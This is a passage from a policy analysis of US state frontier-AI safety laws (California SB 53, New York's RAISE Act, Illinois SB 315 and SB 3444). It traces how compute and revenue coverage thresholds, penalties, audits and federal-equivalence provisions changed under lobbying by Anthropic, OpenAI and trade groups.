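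The proposal would make it illegal for a company to make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, in amounts that Anthropic left open, and companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. That grace period is sensible for a late or incomplete document but much less so for a lie. The outline does not exclude lies from it, so a company could mislead the public until somebody caught it and then correct the statement.

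Anthropic also relied on the ban on false statements to protect whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's expert group, notes that many existing protections cover employees who report violations of the law. But a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that skipped its own tests and still certified compliance would have broken the law, so existing protections could cover an employee who reported it.

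### What changed from the 2024 letter

In 2024, Anthropic accepted a threshold of $100 million for the cost of training a single model. Its 2025 proposal used the same figure as an example of a threshold for a company's annual revenue. A start-up with one $120 million training run, which SB 1047 would have covered, might be exempt under the 2025 proposal if its revenue and total spending were low enough. The proposal kept computing power and computing cost among its model-based tests, but the dollar amounts it gave as examples applied to the company as a whole.

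The 2025 documents include nothing like Anthropic's 2024 formula for fine-tuning, and they do not settle whether a large company that heavily modifies someone else's model is itself developing a frontier model. Anthropic also asked for periodic review of the thresholds without specifying a direction, whereas it had earlier insisted that officials should only be able to raise them.

The biggest change was dropping shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had described in its 2024 letter as the core of its plan. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and owe nothing under the 2025 proposal if a catastrophe occurred, although ordinary negligence law would still apply.

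Anthropic relied on public disclosure instead of liability. It expected the disclosures to help the public tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and to give policymakers evidence on whether to regulate further. It said it kept the rules light because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The politics had also changed, and Axios described the Trump administration as uninterested in strict rules. Anthropic did not explain why it had dropped liability, so any political motive is a guess.

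### The case for regulating companies instead of models

On the same day as Anthropic's proposal, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail that a law should apply to a developer based on features of the company, such as its research budget, and should then address everything risky that the developer does. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, where he was working by the time it was published. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

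They first argue that training compute is a weak proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Such a model does better when it has more computing power to work on a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold.

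Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A law would have to settle whether to include the compute used to produce artificial training data, and whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. It might also have to deal with a covered model that produces a more efficient design for its successor, which then needs too little compute to be covered. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so cover different models.

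Testing for danger directly would avoid the proxy, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to test. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company could reduce its legal risk by running fewer tests. This is a strong objection to using anything like Anthropic's ASLs as a coverage threshold, and it also applies to the "evaluation performance" criterion in Anthropic's own proposal. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado nevertheless wants Congress to have a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and update a definition based on capabilities. The incentive to avoid testing would be weaker if that office ran the tests itself, but developers would have to give it access to unreleased models.

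Some risks do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might run hundreds of small models together as one capable system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The law regulates drugs one by one, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

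Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's example uses the same figure, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule is better drafted. It counts only spending on AI research, whereas Anthropic's example would also count capital spending of any kind, so a telephone company could exceed the threshold by building masts. Their rule also covers a laboratory with no sales without needing a second, alternative test.

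### The case against

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks before Anthropic's proposal, calls generic developer-level thresholds, such as those based on company size, "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a size test might miss those companies. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A size test might also catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

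Lawmakers can deal with the second problem by requiring developers to meet a compute test as well as the size test, which would exclude the telephone company. But adding a requirement can't bring in a small developer that the size test missed. DeepSeek is also an awkward example for supporters of compute thresholds. The company reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold.

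The California report mainly criticises standard business measures that ignore how the AI industry works. Its objection therefore applies strongly to a revenue threshold, which tracks commercial success, but less to a threshold for AI research spending, which tracks the activity that creates the risk. The report does not recommend relying on compute alone either.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) defend compute more fully in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their April comments on the March draft of the California report. They accept that models do better with more computing per question, but add that, for any fixed amount of it, the model with more training compute tends to do better. On that view, o1 showed that training compute is an incomplete but still useful measure of ability. They also argue that developers usually differ so much in compute that most will know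 whether a law covers them. If so, difficulties in counting compute matter only near the threshold. To protect small companies, Arnold and Bernardo would use explicit exemptions or lighter duties.

A company might also try to avoid a size test by splitting itself into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, convincingly, that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They also make spending sound easier to measure than it is. A company would have to decide which salaries, data purchases and computing bills counted as AI research, and outsiders could not easily check the result.

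Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. A law could impose company-wide duties on any company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold and spends more than a set amount. This would address much of their complaint about o1-mini, because a company with one very large model would also owe duties for its small ones. A small company with only a small, dangerous model would still not be covered. California moved towards a hybrid nine days after Anthropic's proposal, when an Assembly committee took up amendments adding a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53's compute test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

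### Which ASL features the proposal kept

Anthropic described the Secure Development Framework as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The proposal kept the general method of Anthropic's policy: a company would write and publish a plan for how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will use. The proposal left out the policy's levels, so a company would not have to set capability thresholds or tie particular safeguards to them.

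The proposal also omits a commitment that Anthropic's own policy contained at the time, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Under the proposal, a company whose tests found a serious danger could still release the model, provided its own framework allowed this and it described the results honestly. The list of minimum contents also does not mention protecting a model's weights from theft, a central part of the ASLs, although in March Anthropic had specifically welcomed the expert group's interest in how companies prevent such theft.

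Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary. It would, but companies could still change the promises in those disclosures, because each framework would include a procedure for its own amendment. Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026, according to the current policy's changelog. A statute that had copied the 2025 ASLs would have needed rewriting to match those revisions. The 2025 proposal would have allowed all five versions, but it would also have let a competitor revise its framework to promise less.

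## California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue line

When the state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none on May 28, 2025, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The duty to publish a safety framework was added later, in the Assembly, according to the Senate's floor analysis. Wiener added it on July 8, the day after Anthropic published its transparency proposal, and changed the coverage threshold three times over the next two months.

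### How the definition changed

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) summarised the new text for the legislators who would vote on it. The bill applied to a "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition had no financial test. According to Wiener's draft findings, it didn't need one because a threshold of 10^26 "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

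On July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up amendments that required a large developer to have annual gross revenue above $100 million, in addition to meeting the compute threshold. The amendments also deleted the finding that the compute threshold already excluded everyone but rich companies. The committee explained that Newsom's expert group had called compute an imperfect measure on its own, and that a revenue condition would spare smaller start-ups. It cited Anthropic's July 7 blog post for the $100 million figure.

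By September 2 the revenue threshold had risen fivefold, from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly's floor analysis explained the new figure with the same sentence about start-ups that the committee had used in July, changing only the number. It did not mention the increase or give a reason for it.

Three days later Wiener split the covered companies into two groups. All companies above the compute threshold would have some duties, and the revenue test would decide which of them had additional ones. Because he made these changes on the Assembly floor, the bill had to go back to the privacy committee, which approved it by 12 votes to 1 on September 11. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to the amendments by 29 to 8 on September 13, according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service. Newsom signed it on September 29.

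| Text of | Who had duties | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Attorney general, by regulation |
| July 17 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Attorney general, by regulation |
| September 2 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Attorney general, by regulation |
| September 5 (final) | All developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

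A laboratory that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $300 million a year would have had every duty in the bill under both July texts, none under the September 2 text, and only the basic ones under the September 5 text. A similar laboratory earning $50 million would have become exempt in mid-July and been covered again in September. The final law therefore covers more companies than the July 17 version, but requires less of those earning between $100 million and $500 million. The revenue test exempted smaller developers entirely in the September 2 text, but the law exempts them from only some duties, so describing the test as a loophole for small developers is only partly right about the law.

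### Which duties fall on whom

The revenue test in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The July amendments had counted only the developer's own revenue, which would have let a conglomerate stay under the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

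| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report when releasing a model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, contact details | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
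| Risks from a model used inside the company | None required | Send summaries of assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same |
| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No such statements about following its own framework |
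| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who work on these risks | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report requires very little information. A company could complete it from its own marketing page, and readers would not learn from it whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The duty to report incidents is more useful because it applies regardless of the company's revenue.

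The penalty clause, in the last row of the table, matters more than the public debate about the bill suggests. It covers only large frontier developers, so the $500 million line determines who can be fined as well as who has to write a framework. If a developer with revenue of $300 million hides a serious incident or lies about its model's dangers, it breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty under this act and would have to use another law. Employees, however, can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

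The fines are small for companies above the line. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large". SB 1047 would have allowed at least ten times as much for a first violation, although its final version allowed penalties mostly after harm had occurred. Under SB 53, the attorney general can act before harm occurs, a power that Wiener had largely given up in August 2024. SB 53 also gives companies no grace period to correct a violation, while Anthropic's July proposal would have allowed 30 days.

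A test based on the previous year's revenue also takes effect late. A start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028, perhaps a year after its models had come into wide use. A laboratory with no sales would never become one, because Wiener's amendments took the revenue figure from Anthropic's examples but not the spending figure.

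### Counting compute

The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company is a frontier developer. The rule is sensible because so much of a model's ability now comes from the later steps. A developer could easily have stayed under a threshold that counted only the first run.

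It is less clear whether the law covers a company that modifies somebody else's model. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, and the firm itself has used only a small fraction of that. On the natural reading, the firm has no duties. The July amendments lacked this wording, so a firm that fine-tuned a big model might have had to count the original developer's computing as its own.

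SB 53 has no separate fine-tuning threshold like the one in SB 1047. The final version of the 2024 bill would have covered a company that spent $40 million and used 5 × 10^25 operations to modify another developer's model, but the 2025 law does not cover it. Trade groups also wanted the law to state that the original developer is not responsible for a model that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but it does not say so outright.

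In September, Wiener also narrowed which models the bill covered, a change that drew less attention than the revenue figure. Under the July texts, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations also had duties for its smaller general-purpose models, unless it explained in its safety framework why they posed no material catastrophic risk. That was close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan had accepted as a sensible step, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law. The final law applies its reporting and framework duties only to models above the threshold, so a small, efficient reasoning model like o1-mini would again fall outside them, whoever made it. Only the whistleblower rules still extend to a frontier developer's smaller models.

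### The harm threshold

The July 8 text set the harm threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The committee's amendments cut the number of people to 50. A fall in share value does not count as damage, so a company's $2 billion stock loss after an embarrassing failure would not be a catastrophe under the law.

Besides being large enough, the harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it escapes the control of its developer or user, or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The law excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful federal activity.

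Wiener narrowed the bill's cyberattack provision during the summer. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack would fall outside the definition however many people died. Anthropic's July proposal had the same gap, but nothing in the record connects the two. Anthropic did not use the gap itself, since the framework it published in December to comply with SB 53 covers offensive cyber abilities.

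### What the expert group advised

Newsom's working group published its final report in June 2025, and legislators on every side quoted it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces its advice on thresholds, which was that no single measure is adequate. The group thought training compute, if a legislature uses it at all, would work best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. It still considered compute probably the most attractive cost-based measure.

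The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act as a more flexible design. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses systemic risk. But its regulator can also consider the size of the training data, benchmark results, energy use and the number of users. A panel of scientists can also issue an alert about a dangerous model below the threshold. The group recommended most firmly that lawmakers be able to replace the measures when the technology changes, not only update the numbers.

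SB 53 partly follows the expert group's advice by using compute as the first filter. The group had in mind a closer look at the developer or its models as the next step, but the law uses the company's revenue, which does not measure danger. The committee used the group's doubts about compute to justify this revenue test, even though the group had warned against ordinary business measures of company size.

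The review clause also follows the group's advice only partly. Under the July texts, the attorney general could have changed the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. In September Wiener removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. According to the committee, the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. The definitions will change only if legislators pass another bill, which they may not manage every year.

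### Where the companies stood

Anthropic is the only frontier developer in the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. It endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the final amendments. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to act in time. It liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047, and it pointed out that it and its main competitors already did most of what the bill required. Its best argument was that as models become more powerful, a company may be tempted to test and publish less to keep up with competitors, and a legal duty on all developers removes some of that temptation.

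Anthropic also praised the lighter treatment of smaller companies, saying they are less likely to develop powerful models. That is a good reason for a compute threshold but not for the revenue test, which affects only companies that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and so have developed a powerful one.

Anthropic endorsed the bill with three reservations. It called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but thought it might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, which is roughly the power Wiener had just removed.

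Google and Meta took no public position on the bill. At the September 11 hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken one. He replied that he could not speak for them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Three trade associations said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.

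Those three groups opposed the size test. They wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. They quoted the expert group's warning in support. Their argument is sound, but they overstated the problem by writing that the bill dealt with models above 10^26 operations only if a company with $500 million in revenue had developed them. By then, the bill also imposed duties on smaller developers. Despite their concern about dangerous small developers, the groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for less detailed disclosure, which would have eased the law's demands on large ones.

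Another association, the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. It criticised an "arbitrary" threshold of $100 million in computing costs and proposed one based on capabilities and uses. No version of the bill from July 8 onwards contained a cost threshold, so the association may have been referring to an earlier draft or confused SB 1047's cost condition with the new revenue figure.

Dixon raised the practical objection at the hearing, asking about dangerous developers who earn less than $500 million. Wiener answered that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", and that few laboratories could afford such large models anyway. His second reason undermines his first, because if only a few rich laboratories can pay for 10^26 operations, the revenue test protects hardly any start-ups.

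The revenue test makes more sense as a precaution against falling prices. SB 1047 applied only to training runs that cost more than $100 million, so cheaper computing would not have brought small companies under it. SB 53 has no cost condition. As the price of 10^26 operations drops, smaller companies will be able to cross the compute threshold, and the revenue test will keep the heavier duties off them, even if their models are as dangerous as the ones that worried legislators in 2025.

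### OpenAI's equivalence route

On August 11, after the first revenue figure and before the second, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom with a different idea about coverage. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they are meeting the AI Act. A safety agreement with a relevant federal agency would also be enough, such as one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for abilities that bear on national security. The letter did not mention SB 53, compute or revenue.

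OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the European code and had already committed to working with the federal center. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily meet, but did not propose a numerical cutoff. If California had granted both requests, its law would in practice have applied only to larger developers that had made no such commitments.

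There is a reasonable case for some kind of equivalence. Lehane wrote that national frameworks can support tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise, which a state cannot do. Writing the same report for the EU, the federal government and California does not make anyone safer. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and could slow innovation without improving safety. A state might also reduce its own paperwork for companies that accept federal testing, to encourage more of them to do so.

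Under Lehane's wording, however, a developer would count as compliant as soon as it signed the code or entered the agreement, and Lehane doesn't explain in the letter how it could lose that status. If a company signed the European code and then skipped the risk assessments it had promised, European officials might act against it, but California would still count it as compliant. An agreement with a federal agency could be even weaker. Without breaking any promise, a company might let federal experts test its models but publish no safety framework, tell Californians nothing about incidents and offer its employees no protection.

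SB 53's equivalence route is much narrower and depends on the developer's conduct. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. It counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and falling short violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

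The route applies only to incident reporting, not to the framework, the release reports or the whistleblower rules. It doesn't extend to the EU code. On an ordinary reading, an agreement between one company and a federal agency would not qualify either, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

OpenAI may have influenced the final bill. The July amendments had no equivalence route, but Wiener included one in the final bill, which he finished less than four weeks after the letter. He also tied the review clause more closely to federal standards. Under the July text, officials had to take federal thresholds into account, while under the final law the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. No public document credits OpenAI with either change, and the committee described the equivalence route only as a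 possible basis for a national standard on incident reports. If OpenAI did prompt the route, Wiener accepted the principle but refused almost everything Lehane had asked for.

### Who caused the revenue line

The evidence points to Anthropic as the source of the $100 million figure. The July 8 text of SB 53 had no revenue test, and the committee cited Anthropic's blog post for the number nine days after the company published it. The citation shows that someone working on the bill had read the post and borrowed from it, but not that Anthropic asked Wiener or the committee to add a revenue test. Anthropic had published its figures as examples for discussion, with research or capital spending as an alternative to revenue. The committee wrote that Wiener had "agreed to" the amendments, which suggests that committee members or staff proposed them.

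The rise to $500 million is much harder to attribute. In September the committee listed it among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", without naming an opponent or matching concerns to changes. The opponents whose arguments it printed seem unlikely sources. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to having a size test, so raising the figure moved the bill further from what they said they wanted. The Chamber of Progress complained about burdens on start-ups but proposed a capability test. OpenAI's request for relief for smaller developers came in the right month to have prompted the change, but it didn't include a figure.

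Raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million benefited companies that had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue between those two figures. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which Wiener named as typical of the companies above the line, would have been large developers under either figure. Their self-interest is not enough to explain the increase, which if anything favoured their smaller rivals. Anthropic supported lighter rules for small companies, but the threshold it published as an example was $100 million, and no document shows it asking for a higher one.

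Newsom's administration is the only participant in the negotiations that witnesses named. Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with stakeholders "including the administration" before the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the final round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had good reason to accept what the governor's staff wanted. The administration is therefore at least as likely as any company to be the source of the $500 million figure. However, neither Wiener nor Billen linked the administration to that change in particular, and the companies may have made their case to the governor instead of the legislature.

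Billen said that the last amendments added transparency requirements for developers below the revenue line and brought the bill closer to the expert group's recommendations. Since mid-July, the bill had covered only developers above that line. The amendments instead made the line a boundary between two sets of duties. On his account, the people who made this change were trying to fix a problem that the revenue test had created.

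## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bills

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. According to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, she did so on condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

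### The two versions of the RAISE Act

The June version used nearly the same coverage threshold as SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers were to estimate the cost much as under SB 1047, counting only the final training run. The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning anyone, regardless of revenue, who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

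The June version also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one, or on the larger one's answers, so that the small model gains similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its computing costs exceeded $5 million, regardless of how few operations its training took. An earlier New York State Senate text had set no minimum cost for distilled models.

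This rule extended a large developer's duties to its own small models but mostly missed cheap copies made by other companies. Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing for a large model and another $8 million to distill a small one from it. The bill would have covered both models. If a rival spent $8 million to distill its own small model from the same large one, that model would also have counted as a frontier model, but the rival would have had no duties because it had not spent $100 million in total. It would have had to make 13 such models to reach that figure.

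The bill's coverage threshold took a model's capabilities into account, which is rare in these laws. The bill defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. Legislators didn't specify how similar the capabilities had to be, so a developer whose smaller model did somewhat worse on tests could have argued that the rule did not apply.

The amendments replaced all of this with California's definitions. The table compares the June text with the amended text that the New York State Senate published.

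| Subject | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers with full duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
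| Developers with basic duties only | None | All other frontier developers |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |

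The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, says the new revenue test narrows the group with the heavier duties. That is true of young laboratories. A company with a $150 million model and $300 million in revenue would have had every duty under the June text but now has only the basic ones.

The amended law covers more models from rich companies because it has no cost condition. If computing cost 50 cents per 10^18 operations, a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $75 million. The June text would have exempted that model regardless of who built it. The amended law covers it, and the developer has the full duties if its revenue is above $500 million.

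The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 have the same scope, except that New York exempts academic research and requires the model to have some connection with the state. The chart also says that neither law applies to small developers, but this isn't quite right, because any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents.

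New York weakened developers' duties more than it narrowed the law's coverage. The June text required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The penalties fell by 90%. The earlier figures matched what SB 1047's July 2024 text would have allowed for a model costing just over $100 million.

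Legislators also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, a provision California does not have. Large frontier developers must share the office's costs and file statements with it, and those that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company.

### Who wanted New York to follow California

OpenAI pressed Hochul to match California's approach but not exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026). OpenAI reasoned that if states copy one another, companies get the predictability of a federal law without waiting for Congress, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". The request may explain why New York adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, but it does not show whether OpenAI cared about the threshold itself. OpenAI's revenue was far above that level, so the company gained no exemption, but it did benefit from lower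 penalties and the removal of the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Some investors wanted states to stay out of model development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) based its case on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state may burden interstate trade. It argued that state rules on model development impose costs outside the state that substantially outweigh the benefits inside it, and leave developers few ways to reduce those costs. It proposed that states instead regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders.

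The New York amendments address OpenAI's complaint much better than a16z's. A company that already complies with SB 53 now has little extra to do in New York. But New York still regulates how a company in California prepares its models, which a16z objected to.

Hochul also faced a hostile White House. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that she acted soon after an executive order that threatened to sue states and cut their broadband funding over their AI laws. She may have thought that a text California had already enacted would be easier to defend than a stricter one, but this is a guess about her motives.

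Anthropic lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has advocated for, without distinguishing between the two versions. OpenAI has also claimed some credit, telling Fortune that it worked with New York's lawmakers on safety frameworks and penalties for breaking the rules. Both companies could support the amended law without changing much, because they already published most of what it requires.

### SB 315 and the independent audit

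Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in 2027, but large developers do not need a safety framework or an audit until 2028.

The text the Illinois Senate passed, reproduced in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses California's coverage threshold, with the same compute figure and $500 million revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template. The Illinois law also stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

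The new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If a start-up's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and the audit requirement applies to it from that April.

Under the Senate's text, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a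 summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor has to judge whether the company complied with the law, not the quality of its safety framework. If a framework promises only one test, of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and allows release whatever the result, a company that runs the test, releases the model and reports the result honestly should pass. The audit is still useful because it makes false claims of compliance much harder to sustain, and outsiders have little means of checking such claims under the California and New York laws. The main weakness, familiar from financial auditing, is that an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

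Anthropic's support for this law was a change of position, since in 2024 it was uneasy about letting a state agency write binding rules for SB 1047's auditors. SB 315 gives it less reason to worry because auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" instead of an agency's rules. Such standards probably do not yet exist for frontier AI safety.

OpenAI backed the law too. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) names independent audits as one of three core elements that other states should copy, along with published safety frameworks and incident reporting. Lehane also warns of "policy creep" if states add much else, and argues that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts. The Illinois audit fits that division because a private auditor checks the developer and the state mostly receives the results.

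Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker, when he signed SB 315, blamed Congress's inaction on politicians "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. But two of the companies with the most to lose from the bill's new duties had supported them.

SB 315 also lets federal standards replace more of a developer's state duties than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a federal standard can replace only the duty to report incidents. Under the Senate's text of SB 315, a developer could satisfy the whole Illinois act by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. That federal standard must require audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer that fails to meet it violates Illinois law. In 2025 Lehane asked California for an equally broad substitution, but his version would have let developers qualify by signing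 an agreement. The Illinois bill does not allow that.

### SB 3444, where coverage brings protection

OpenAI also supported a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train or has a computing cost above $100 million. SB 1047 and New York's June text used the same two figures but joined them with "and" instead of "or".

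With "or" between the two tests, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations but cost $40 million would count, and so would a $120 million model below 10^26 operations. The bill did not define computing cost, so a company just under $100 million might have tried to count failed runs and experiments to reach the threshold. A company would not want to do that under most AI safety laws, but under this bill a covered developer could escape liability for a catastrophe.

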